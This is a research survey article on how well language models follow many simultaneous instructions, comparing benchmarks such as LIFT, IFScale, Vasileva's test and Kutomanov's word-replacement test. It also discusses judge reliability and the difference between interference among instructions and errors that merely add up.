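Real documents often have different rules for different parts. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), from the AI developer AI21 Labs, tests this case by having a model write a document from a topic and an outline. Most instructions apply to only one section. For example, in a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Code checks some instructions, and a judge model checks others, including what each section must cover. The score is a weighted share of the instructions met, so it behaves like a per-instruction rate.

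As the number of instructions grew from the lowest setting to the highest, GPT-5.5's score on short documents fell from 0.97 to 0.93, while the score of GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model from an earlier generation, fell from 0.71 to 0.47. On long documents, GPT-5.5 fell from 0.98 to 0.91 and nano from 0.67 to 0.47. The stronger model kept over 90% of its starting score, and the weaker one kept about two thirds.

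Goldstein and colleagues also held the number of instructions for one section fixed and added more instructions for the rest of the document. Each increase lowered GPT-5 nano's score on the section by 5.5%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. A strong model can apparently write one section with little interference from the instructions for the others, which should help people who generate long reports from templates.

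The contrast between GPT-5.5 and nano is weak evidence about model generations, though, because the two differ in size as well as age. The judge is also imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotators, where 1 is a perfect score.

A second set of tasks in LIFT has no outline, and every instruction applies to the whole document. On these tasks GPT-5.5 scored 0.71, the same as nano, and no model scored above 0.85. The tasks contain far fewer instructions than the densest outlined ones, and Goldstein and colleagues report that the number of instructions doesn't explain the closed models' lower scores. Stronger models' gains don't seem limited to rules they can deal with locally, such as a word that may go anywhere or a section that must be in German, because many of Vasileva's instructions also apply to the whole answer, and GPT-5.5 led that test by a wide margin. Its tie with nano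 on LIFT remains unexplained, and is evidence against the expectation that a stronger model will do better on every test.

### Newer models that score lower

LIFT also includes two cases where a newer model does worse than an older one from the same developer. The table gives average scores on the two kinds of task.

| Model | With an outline | Without an outline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
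| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are generally more capable than the models above them in the table, so the ability to follow many instructions doesn't automatically improve as models do. The differences are small with an outline but five and seven points without one, which is enough to matter to a developer who upgrades and expects old prompts to work better. The same thing happened in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors. The limit has risen a long way over a year or so, but not every generation has raised it.

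There is little evidence on the latest models. Nobody seems to have published results for the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on IFScale, LIFT or Vasileva's test. The closest result is for Claude Fable 5.1, which scores slightly below the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on AdvancedIF, the benchmark with expert-written checklists.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for the model, reports about 40 test results, but none for following many instructions in one prompt. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes lost track of "the original request or earlier constraints" when a user sent new directions partway through a task, and that Astra handles this better, but it gives no figure for the improvement.

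It does give figures for a related skill. In one retrieval test, a conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. With conversations of roughly half a million to a million tokens, the score rose from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 96.3% for Astra. Better retrieval should help when a rule sits far back in a long conversation. It would help much less with a prompt like Eliav's, where the rules are all in one short list and the hard part is satisfying them together.

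## The view that instruction counts do not measure a model's limit

Both of these views treat the number of instructions as a measure of load, but they disagree about how much load a model can handle. Kutomanov, an independent researcher, disputed their shared assumption in October 2026. Kutomanov argued that when all the instructions concern one text, a longer list makes the task harder for a person as much as for a model, so a falling score doesn't show the model's limit.

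### Instructions that share one text

Each added rule shrinks the set of answers that satisfy all the others. In the kitchen shop example, a limit of 120 words alone leaves a vast number of acceptable answers. Three bullet points, the phrase "proof of purchase" and a fixed closing sentence use up some of those words, and the facts from the booklet have to fit into the rest.

Kutomanov lists nine criteria for measuring instruction load and calls independence the main one. Instructions are independent in this sense if each governs its own part of the answer and the parts don't overlap. Any correct version of one part can then stand beside any correct version of another, so a tenth instruction leaves the first nine exactly as hard as they were. If the model still does worse on those nine, the cause lies in the model. (This is a property of the task, unlike the independence of misses behind the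 product rule, which Kutomanov doesn't require.)

A coding test in *When Instructions Multiply* shows what can happen when instructions aren't independent of each other. Models wrote short Python programs under up to six style rules, one of which limited every line to 79 characters. When that was the only rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. With the other five rules added, the rates fell to 2% and 20%. One of those five requires the MIT License notice, legal text whose lines easily run over 79 characters, and this may account for much of the drop. The models may also have lost track of the rule. The figures can't separate the two explanations, which is Kutomanov's point.

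In the same test, GPT-4o met all six rules in 68% of its programs, against 13% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the six rules could be met together, and because all three models had the same rules and problems, the difficulty of the task can't by itself explain the gap between them. Shared text undermines the claim that a model's limit is six rules, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that one model handles those rules better than another. Most of the evidence that newer models have improved consists of such comparisons.

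Removing contradictory combinations doesn't make the remaining instructions independent, because a model must still satisfy them in the same sentences. In IFScale, for example, simply listing the required words would be easy. The difficulty comes from having to fit them into a coherent report, where how easily one word fits depends on which others the report must contain.

### Instructions of unequal difficulty

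The number of instructions a model can follow measures its limit only if the instructions are about equally hard. GPT-4o followed instructions about titles far more reliably than instructions about exact character counts, so the same model can score differently on two tests of ten instructions each.

Even instructions of the same type can differ in how often a model follows them. Dong and colleagues took 48 requests that specified a length and varied that length from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail, although the higher limit is easier to meet.

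Wording also affects scores. GPT-5's drop to 78% on near-copies of IFEval prompts was measured across ten versions of each prompt, the original and nine new ones. Only three of the new versions were plain rewordings. The table shows each kind of change separately. In the three middle columns, a model gets credit only if it passes the original prompt and all three variants of that kind.

| Model | Original only | Three rewordings | Three with an extra instruction | Three with a changed requirement or task | All ten versions |
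|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Rewording lowered GPT-5's score by about five points and that of the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo by 13. Some of each drop may be due to chance, since a model that occasionally fails at random has four opportunities to fail instead of one. GPT-5 passes all four versions more often than the 85% expected if its failures were unrelated from one version to the next, so its failures must fall largely on the same requests. Comparing these results with four runs of the identical prompt would separate the effect of wording from chance.

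Adding an unscored instruction lowered all four models' performance more than rewording did, even though the added instruction was meant not to conflict with the original ones. This fits Kutomanov's claim that compatible instructions can still make each other harder to follow.

### How the checker changes the result

Kutomanov also asks for a computable check, meaning that a program derives the correct answer from the task itself and no opinion enters the score. Tests with judge models violate this, sometimes badly. *When Instructions Multiply* compares the two methods on prompts whose instructions code can check:

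| Instructions per prompt | Program: answers that meet all | GPT-4o as judge: answers that meet all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

The judge's scores fell by 16 points between five and ten instructions, when the real fall was 36. The program's figures match the scores for GPT-4o's answers, so the model was apparently grading its own output. Several of the instructions also involve counting characters, sentences or paragraphs, and a model that miscounts while writing is likely to miscount while grading.

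GPT-4o is an old judge, and code is better suited than any judge to checking these instructions. Xu and colleagues used three newer judges for COMPLEXIF: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The seven-point average shift between judges was consistent in direction. Opus was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 tested models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between any two judges' rankings, where 1 means the same order.

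Single verdicts were less reliable than the judges' low rate of disagreement suggests. Each judge passes about 90% of items, so two judges would often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues suggest that these disagreements average out over thousands of items, which would explain the stable ranking.

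A lenient judge is less likely to distort a ranking than a claim about limits, because leniency may also make the decline look smaller, as it did with GPT-4o. Kutomanov gives a similar warning about SEQUOR, a 2026 test with 50-turn conversations. Its judge wrongly rejects 11.5% of correct answers, which is about the size of the decline the test reports for a single instruction. A constant error rate would lower early and late scores alike, so it could not cause the decline, but the data don't show whether the error rate grows as the conversation gets longer.

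### A test made of word replacements

The other six criteria cover matters such as repeatability and protection against memorized test questions. Kutomanov found no existing type of test that met all nine, and designed one in which each instruction replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. It works as follows:

1. A program draws pairs of words from a list of 2,220 short nouns. Each pair is a rule, such as "james -> hang" or "reign -> steal". No word appears in two rules, so applying one never affects another.
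2. The program shuffles the words to be replaced together with background words that no rule mentions, and sets the result in lines of ten words.
3. The model has to copy the text, apply every rule wherever it fits, and change nothing else.
4. The program works out the correct copy and compares it with the model's, line by line. Each place that needed a replacement is one trial, right or wrong. If the model skips a line, every trial in it counts as wrong.

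With those two rules, "reign cab reign luck" becomes "steal cab steal luck". The full example has 20 words, and "james" and "reign" occur five times each, which gives ten trials. The correct way to handle "reign" doesn't depend on what the model does with "james". All the rules are the same kind, and nobody has to judge the result.

Kutomanov ran the test on GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024. The 2,958 prompts had between one and 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words, for 642,430 trials in all. The model's measured capacity was about 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct, or about 18 to 19 when it had to replace every word in the text. The margin of error is roughly five or six rules for the first figure and four for the second.

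These capacities come from a statistical model of the *log-odds* of a right replacement, the natural logarithm of the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. A 95% chance of being right means odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.9. Because some prompts are harder than others, averaging 95% over all prompts requires log-odds of about 5.0 on a typical one. Under the lightest load, with one rule at the start of a short text that needs few replacements, GPT-4o mini's estimated log-odds are 18.8, so they can fall by about 13.8 before its average accuracy drops below 95%.

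Rules use up this reserve in two ways. A list of *m* rules costs 0.43 × log₂ *m*, and a rule in place *r* on the list costs 0.041 × (*r*⁰·⁷⁴ − 1). Kutomanov defines the capacity as the *m* at which the cost of the list, plus the place costs of all its rules, equals the reserve:

0.43 log₂ *m* + Σ 0.041(*r*⁰·⁷⁴ − 1) = 13.8, with the sum running from *r* = 2 to *m*

The solution is about 38. Using the measured averages instead of the smooth formulas gives 37. Replacing every word takes away about nine more, so the capacity drops to 18 or 19.

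This definition makes "37 rules at 95% correct" easy to misread. It adds up the losses from every rule's place on the list, but a single replacement is affected only by its own place and the list's length. By the same formulas, the last rule on a list of 37 loses about 2.8 of the 18.8, and the model would still apply it correctly more than 99.9% of the time. The capacity is better understood as an index for comparing models. Kutomanov states that it is not the point at which a single replacement falls to 95% correct.

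No real prompt could meet the conditions behind the larger figure, either, because they combine a short text with rare replacements. If only one distinct word in 16 needs replacing, 37 rules require a text of at least 592 words, which is more than the 274 or so at which length begins to lower accuracy.

The number of rules did not determine accuracy by itself, even in a test designed to measure load by counting rules. In the raw results, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right when it had eight rules and a text made up of only the eight words to be replaced. With eight rules and a longer text containing 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right.

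In 995 of the 2,958 prompts, about a third, the model skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped before the end of the text. Each doubling of the text's length multiplied the odds of such an error by about 11. The number of rules made no difference once length and the share of words to replace were equal, so a limit on instructions doesn't explain these errors.

These results all come from GPT-4o mini, an old, small model. Kutomanov warns that larger models may follow different laws, and has not yet published results for any. Cost is one obstacle. The GPT-4o mini run would have cost about $6 at list prices, while a full run on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would cost an estimated $9,500. The method can't show whether the limit is rising until someone measures several generations of models. Other researchers can at least repeat the work, because the data and code are public except for the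 procedure that chose which combinations of length and rules to test.

### Why a test with shared text may still be needed

Someone who builds products with these models could accept the whole argument and still prefer a test like COMPLEXIF. Xu and colleagues designed it around the observation that users combine requirements, add them at different points in a conversation and expect one answer to satisfy them all. The shop's developer needs a model that can fit the bullets, the warranty terms and the closing sentence into 120 words. Much of the skill this takes is in making the requirements work together. The word-replacement test deliberately removes that difficulty, so a model could replace words flawlessly and still write a poor letter for the shop.

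The number of instructions still has some practical use. Within a single test, *When Instructions Multiply* could predict how often a model followed every instruction from the count alone, with an error of about 10%. Problems arise when people apply a number from one kind of prompt to another, such as from required words in a long report to rules in a customer-service message.

Kutomanov accepts that tests closer to real use are harder to turn into measurements, and proposes putting a real prompt alongside the word-replacement task and counting how many more replacements the model gets wrong. The extra errors would be converted into an equivalent number of rules. A prompt might "weigh" as much as 12 replacements, for example, and a developer could compare that weight with the model's capacity.

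The conversion assumes that a real prompt lowers accuracy in the same way as extra replacement rules do, which Kutomanov says experiments have yet to establish. This assumption may be wrong, since an instruction like "Keep a warm but professional tone" may be hard to follow in a letter that refuses a refund but might barely affect how accurately a model copies nouns. A useful experiment would measure a set of real prompts in the new unit and check whether models break more rules in the prompts that score higher. If a plain count of the rules predicted the failures just as well, developers would have little reason to use the new unit.

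## Do instructions interfere, or do separate errors add up?

In Kutomanov's word-replacement test, instructions can't interfere with each other, but in ordinary prompts they might. If errors only add up, someone like the shop's developer won't gain from choosing the rules cleverly and needs a model that breaks each rule less often. But if particular rules clash, dropping or rewording one could help the model follow several others.

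### What each answer predicts

If errors only add up, a model should follow each instruction as often in a long list as when that instruction appears alone, whereas interference between instructions would lower that rate.

Instructions can interfere because every extra rule makes all the others slightly harder to follow, or because two particular rules conflict, as a tight word limit does with a demand for the full warranty terms.

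Researchers test for interference in two ways. Some compare how often a model follows an instruction alone with how often it follows the same instruction alongside others. Others look only at prompts with several instructions and check whether failures tend to occur together in the same answer. A model's success rate on each instruction could drop from 95% alone to 70% alongside others while its failures remain independent, so the second method can miss a large loss that the first detects.

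### Ten instructions at once

*When Instructions Multiply* gives each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval between one and ten compatible instructions, drawn from 15 types that code can check. With ten instructions, GPT-4o followed 85% of the individual instructions and followed all ten in 21% of its answers. If it missed each instruction independently, it would follow all ten in about 20% of answers (0.85^10).

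The same calculation works for other models. The table compares the measured rate at which each model followed every instruction with two predictions, one based on its success rate with a single instruction and one based on its per-instruction success rate when given ten instructions.

| Model | Per-instruction rate with 1 | Per-instruction rate with 10 | All ten, predicted from first rate | All ten, predicted from second rate | All ten, measured |
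|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 98% | 96% | 82% | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 66% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 11% | under 1% | 0% |

The second prediction is always within about six points of the measured rate, so errors in the same answer are close to independent, and they do add up. The first prediction is much too high for most of the models because they follow each instruction less often when there are nine others.

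For GPT-4o, the two effects are of similar size. Missing each of ten instructions at its single-instruction rate of 6% would lower its rate of following all ten from 100% to 54%. With ten instructions, its miss rate per instruction rises to 15%, which lowers the rate of following all ten further, to 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 72B both succeed 95% of the time with one instruction, but with ten, Claude succeeds 48% of the time and Qwen 2%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

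Some instructions are harder than others, so the paper repeats the test with a separate success rate for each type. Multiplying the rates for instructions given alone produces a prediction for ten instructions that is off by 34 percentage points, averaged over six models. The error falls to two points when the rates come from instructions given alongside others.

Using each instruction's own success rate instead of the average matters most when one instruction fails much more often than the others. In the paper's coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed an average of 80% of the individual instructions when given six at once. Raising that average to the sixth power predicts that about 26% of programs would meet all six. Only 1% did, because the model broke the line-length limit 98% of the time when it also had the other five instructions to follow.

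The researchers also predict the all-instructions rate from the instruction count alone, using a logistic regression fitted to each model. In this formula, every added instruction multiplies the odds of complete success by the same factor. They fitted it to about half of the tasks and tested it on the rest. Its average error on the writing tasks was four points with five instructions and two points with ten. On code it was off by five or six points, so the "approximately 10%" error in the paper's summary is cautious. About 500 scored answers are enough to fit it for the writing tasks.

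Adding information about which instructions each prompt contained barely improved the formula's predictions. This is partly to be expected, because any two prompts that each use ten of the 15 types share at least five. The formula is also less reliable when extrapolating. When it was fitted to prompts with up to five instructions, it was off by 15 points on prompts with ten. A good fit also does not show why performance declines, since accumulated errors and general load both produce a smooth fall.

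### Fifteen models and 36 kinds of instruction

Vasileva's test, from August 2026, is larger and uses newer models. Each prompt has one to twelve instructions, and code ran 369,753 checks on the answers. The 36 kinds of instruction include tables and small logic puzzles as well as counts, ordering rules and required or forbidden words.

A program draws a random set of instructions, picks values for them, such as a target of 40 to 60 words, and shuffles their order. It then rejects sets that it can prove impossible, such as a request for exactly 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each. It rejects about 32% of the sets of four instructions and 98% of the sets of twelve. The remaining sets can still be very restrictive. For example, the same request with five sentences passes, although every sentence must have exactly ten words.

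Averaged over the models, the per-instruction rate with *k* instructions follows a simple formula:

per-instruction rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added instruction lowers the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. The formula gives 41% at eight instructions and 29% at twelve. Vasileva fitted it on prompts with up to eight instructions, and its average error on longer prompts was only 0.2 percentage points.

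If errors only added up, the per-instruction rate would stay at 72%. The longer prompts did not contain harder instructions, judging by how often models follow each kind alone, and an instruction's place in the prompt made almost no difference. The decline therefore looks like an effect of the overall load of instructions. Vasileva attributes the collapse to accumulation, but uses "interference" only for clashes between particular pairs of instructions. In the wider sense of the word, a falling per-instruction rate is also interference.

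The effect varies widely among the models in the average. An extra instruction lowers Claude Opus 4.7's per-instruction rate by about 2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by about 28%. Some of DeepSeek's decline comes from running out of output tokens, since its rate fell much more slowly when it could write more.

### Are the misses related?

To look for clashes, Vasileva calculated how misses on each pair of instructions correlate within an answer. A correlation of 1 means the model always meets both or misses both, 0 means the results are unrelated, and a negative value means meeting one tends to go with missing the other. The mean over 601 pairs was 0.067. Just over half were between −0.05 and 0.05, and only one was below −0.05.

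The highest correlations are between instructions that depend on the same feature of the answer. An exact sentence count correlates at 0.50 with an acrostic, where the first letters of the sentences spell a word. A model that writes six sentences instead of five breaks both instructions. Purpura and colleagues found a similar overlap in their business-style prompts. For DeepSeek-R1, having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language correlated at 0.87, which is unsurprising because the two instructions ask for nearly the same thing.

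Misses are not always nearly independent. In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva also tested models that select objects from pictures. A model that misreads the picture gets nearly everything wrong, and misses in that test correlated at 0.89.

Even in text, some instructions fail together in ways the headline figure doesn't show. Vasileva asked models to put the answer between tags, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the checker scored the whole response, including the reasoning, and many instructions failed at once. Vasileva takes the median over the 15 models for each pair, so a problem confined to a few models barely affects the result.

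Missing tags also help explain why the models met all eight instructions in 5.7% of answers, even though their average per-instruction rate of 40.7% would predict less than 0.1% if errors were independent. Another part of the gap comes from averaging the rates of strong and weak models before multiplying them.

Raising each model's own rate to the power 8 and then averaging gives 1.5%. Most of that comes from GPT-5.5, whose rate of 0.802 gives 17%. Prompts also differ, with easy sets of eight producing most of the perfect answers and hard sets lowering the average rate. Such differences, along with refusals and missing tags, can account for the rest of the gap.

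Vasileva reports that models beat the independence prediction at every instruction count up to eleven, by as much as 26 points with a single instruction. Instructions can't be helping each other when there is only one. The surplus seems to arise because the prediction uses success rates averaged over all counts, which are far below the rates for single instructions. Vasileva also regards the surplus as a statistical artifact.

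### Random stacks of up to 20

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, conclude the opposite, that clashes between pairs of instructions drive the decline. They used 22 instructions that code can check, such as to return valid JSON (a strict data format), use at most 50 words, write in all lowercase, give three numbered citations or include a section headed "Assumptions". They attached random stacks of up to 20 of these instructions to requests for advice. The table shows the share of individual instructions that each of three models followed.

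| Model | 1 instruction | 5 instructions | 16 instructions | 20 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% |

All three models start at about 96% and still have similar rates at five instructions, but at 20 their rates range from 20% to 60%. Their ranking also depends on the task. On programming problems with 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini's rate was 44%, about the same as Sonnet's. All three developers now offer stronger models.

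Anand and Chattaraj, unlike Vasileva, kept impossible combinations of instructions, arguing that nobody removes them from real prompts. They list 15 pairs that no answer can satisfy. Nine of these pairs require valid JSON, which can't open with "Answer:" or contain a Markdown heading. Others combine all-lowercase text with a label that needs a capital letter, or a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150.

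A stack of 20 leaves out only two of the 22 instructions. The chance that it includes both members of a given pair is (20/22) × (19/21), or 82%, so it contains about 12 of the 15 impossible pairs on average, and never fewer than three. No model could follow every instruction in such a stack, so these results don't measure how many compatible instructions a model can manage.

Impossible pairs can explain only part of the decline. Many of them share an instruction, so dropping the JSON instruction resolves nine at once. A writer who dropped as few instructions as possible would still lose about 8% of them in a random stack of five and about 18% in a random stack of 20. That could account for more than half of the fall at five instructions and, at 20, about half of Sonnet's 36-point fall and about a quarter of GPT-5-mini's 76-point fall. The estimate covers only the listed pairs, and some groups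 of three or more instructions may also be impossible.

A model may also choose poorly which instructions to follow. If it follows the instruction to use JSON in a typical set of 20 instructions, it can satisfy at most about 11 of them.

### What models do with impossible requests

In a separate test, Vasileva gave models 444 prompts whose instructions couldn't all be followed, to see which ones they would give up. Models included required words even when those words contained a banned letter, but they usually obeyed a ban on digits even when the prompt also required numbers written in digits. Models therefore don't consistently favor requirements over prohibitions.

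Models also seldom mention that instructions conflict. In *VCIFBench*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) gave ten models that can process video 100 requests with hidden contradictions. One request asked for the ingredients visible in a cooking video but allowed nouns only for people and utensils. Only 60 of the 1,000 responses pointed out a conflict. If the shop's developer added "Return the answer as JSON" to a prompt that already requires a fixed closing sentence, most models would probably choose one rule without warning the developer.

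### Testing every pair

Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs of their instructions, and compared how often a model met both with the product of its success rates on each one alone. Of the 216 pairs that can be met together, Sonnet failed significantly more often than expected on 26, or 12%. The paper gives a 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, which doesn't contain its own estimate, so the exact share is uncertain. Some of the clashes are too large to dismiss, though:

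| First instruction | Second instruction | First alone | Second alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five bullets | "Assumptions" section with at least two items | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Valid JSON | First line of at most ten words | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Three numbered citations | At least two named sources | 90% | 85% | 5% |
| At most 50 words | "Reasoning" heading | 100% | 100% | 40% |

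The first pair probably fails because Sonnet writes five bullets for its advice and then adds more for the assumptions. A careful writer could include the assumptions in the five bullets or write them without bullets. The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 answers per pair, so the smaller differences between pairs mean little.

Sonnet also had 42 pairs that did better than expected, about as many as its 41 clashes (the 26 above and the 15 impossible pairs). For example, asking for a particular section can help a model name its sources because it gives them an obvious place. Counting only the clashes would exaggerate how much instructions interfere with each other on average.

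Clashes between pairs of instructions also don't explain why GPT-5-mini does so badly. It had the fewest clashes of the three models (36, including impossible pairs) but the steepest decline. Anand and Chattaraj attribute its decline to separate errors adding up, but that can't lower the share of individual instructions a model follows. More plausible causes are the general load of handling many instructions, or clashes that appear only among three or more instructions.

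### How far the two studies agree

In both studies, models follow each instruction less often as the list grows. The studies disagree about clashes between pairs of instructions, largely because they measure those clashes differently.

In the five-bullet example, suppose that adding the "Assumptions" section makes a model break the bullet rule every time, while it always writes the section correctly. Comparing these results with those for each instruction alone would show a severe clash. But the results never vary within the combined prompts, so they would show no correlation. Vasileva's near-zero correlations are therefore good evidence that misses are unrelated for a given list of instructions, but they can't rule out that one instruction makes another fail.

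Vasileva's filter also removes the most extreme clashes before testing, while a stack of 20 instructions in the other study contains many of them. Any given pair of Vasileva's instruction types appears in fewer than 1% of four-instruction prompts, so most of the evidence about a pair comes from longer prompts, where many other errors occur. The design therefore works well for measuring load but is poorly suited to finding a few pairs that interfere.

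COMPLEXIF seems to contradict both studies, because Xu and colleagues found no decline in the per-instruction rate with up to three program-checked instructions. Three may be too few to create much load, and their eight-try filter would also have removed many bad combinations. On the judged tasks, which had up to 20 instructions, models followed 84% to 93% of individual instructions, regardless of how many they were given. Many of those instructions concern tone, audience or scope, which often don't conflict. For example, a model can write for beginners in a friendly tone.

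The findings can be reconciled if instructions interfere more when they compete for the same part of the answer. Goldstein and colleagues found that rules for other sections of a document barely affected how well GPT-5.5 wrote a given section. The losses are much larger when the rules all apply to one short text. No study has yet added instructions to a fixed set and compared those that apply to the same text with those that apply elsewhere, using the same models and checks. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the decline comes from the load of added instructions and how much from clashes between them.

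### Which instructions fail first

Vasileva's results differ greatly between kinds of instruction. For each of eight kinds, the table shows how often the 15 models followed the instruction when it was given alone, and their average success over all counts from one to twelve instructions.

| Instruction | Alone | Average over all counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
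| Last word of each sentence starts the next | 86% | 30% |
| Short and long sentences alternate | 87% | 38% |
| Sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |

As more instructions are added to a prompt, success rates fall from their single-instruction levels about twice as fast for instructions about counts and structure as for instructions about particular words or letters. Vasileva's explanation is that a model only has to include a word once, but has to keep track of a sentence count until the end. In support, success rates tend to fall fastest for instructions that models narrowly miss, such as by writing 48 words when the target is 50.

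Banning a letter doesn't fit this explanation well. The model has to avoid the letter throughout the answer, yet the success rate hardly falls as instructions are added (47% alone, 51% on average). This may be partly because fewer other instructions compete with a letter ban over the same text. By contrast, 14 of the 36 kinds of instruction depend on how the answer divides into sentences, so an exact sentence count in an eight-instruction prompt typically appears with two or three others that also restrict the sentences.

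Errors in the checker may also account for some of the decline. An audit found that the checker sometimes treated tables and bullet lists as sentences, so a correct answer could fail a sentence rule because it contained a list that another instruction required. Vasileva corrected this for several kinds of instruction and rescored the answers, but the list of corrected checks does not include the one for exact sentence count.

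Anand and Chattaraj found a similar order. As instructions were added, compliance fell most for format and length rules and least for rules about words. But pairs of instructions that cannot both be followed inflate the difference. The four instructions that declined fastest (JSON, an opening "Answer:", a closing "Summary:" line and exactly five bullets) each belong to at least one such pair, while the two that held up best, avoiding "however" and avoiding question marks, belong to none. Xu, Wu and Chang's video tasks had fewer instructions per prompt, and success with an exact sentence count fell from 90% with up to three instructions to 70% with six or more. Summarizing the video was much harder for models than meeting the sentence count in both groups of prompts, but it did not get harder in longer lists.

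A model given mostly length, count and ordering rules is therefore likely to fail with far fewer instructions than a test of required words, such as IFScale, suggests. A long list of banned phrases may cause little decline in compliance.

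## Does added context harm by its length, its number of items or its content?

The shop's prompt contains eight rules and a nine-page warranty booklet, and the booklet can cause mistakes even when the model has only one question to answer. The mistakes could come from the booklet's length, its number of entries, or the entries that resemble the one the customer needs. Longer prompts usually have more entries and more similar entries too, so only a controlled experiment can separate these causes.

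### Two early findings

In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the models of the time solved fewer of them. The same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that six families of models used a fact less reliably when it was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the start or end.

Newer models mostly cope with added length and with facts placed in the middle of a document. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless words in front of questions from four tests, and GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by less than a point on each. In an experiment by Eliav, five recent models recalled 98% to 100% of facts from documents of up to about 64,000 tokens. The questions covered facts near the start, middle and end, so recall can't have been much worse in the middle.

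### Many items, each of them easy

A user who pastes in 500 film reviews and asks how many are positive gives the model a long prompt and 500 separate judgments to make. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tried to separate the effects of prompt length and number of items. They gave 16 models eight tasks, such as counting positive reviews, counting odd or even numbers, and adding up the answers to arithmetic problems, with between 2 and 2,000 items.

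A model might fail on 500 reviews only because a few of them are hard to judge. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues first gave every model the items one at a time, 2,500 for most tasks, and kept only those that all the models got right. They also dropped three tasks and two models with poor results on single items. In the remaining tasks, they kept between 89% and nearly 100% of the items. They then drew five random sets of each size from these items.

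With fewer than 50 items, the average success rate was above 60% on every task except arithmetic. It fell slowly at first and more noticeably above 200 items. With 1,000 or more, no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000 the rates were below 20%. Across all sizes, GPT-5 averaged 81.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.3%, compared with 37.7% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shuffling the items made little difference.

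Much of this collapse could come from small errors adding up, because only an exact total counted as correct. A model that misjudges one review in a thousand would get through 1,000 reviews without a mistake only 37% of the time. Its total would be right a little more often than that, because opposite mistakes can cancel out. A count of 503 positive reviews when the true number is 500 fails this test, though many users would be satisfied with it.

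Scattered slips don't explain all the failures. In a second version of the test, the models listed a verdict on each item before giving the total. When Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, it had misjudged between five and six items on average, while Grok 4 Fast had misjudged 117. Models also made mistakes adding up verdicts that were all correct. At 2,000 items, nearly 30% of the outputs were too garbled for a program to read, perhaps partly because 2,000 verdicts use up much of the 20,000-token output limit.

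The models left out some of the items in 171 of 4,620 runs, and they suggested splitting the list into batches in only 27 of those.

To test length separately, Chen and colleagues added filler to every item. The filler was a few sentences beginning "The grass is green", repeated seven times between labels that marked it as irrelevant. The average item grew from 136 to 326 tokens, but the number of judgments stayed the same. For any number of items, success rates were about the same with and without the filler. The researchers also compared sets made from the longest and shortest real items. Among prompts with the same number of items, length had almost no correlation with success (−0.05 to 0.12).

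Across all the prompts, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and at −0.37 with length. The correlation with length probably arises mostly because prompts with more items are longer.

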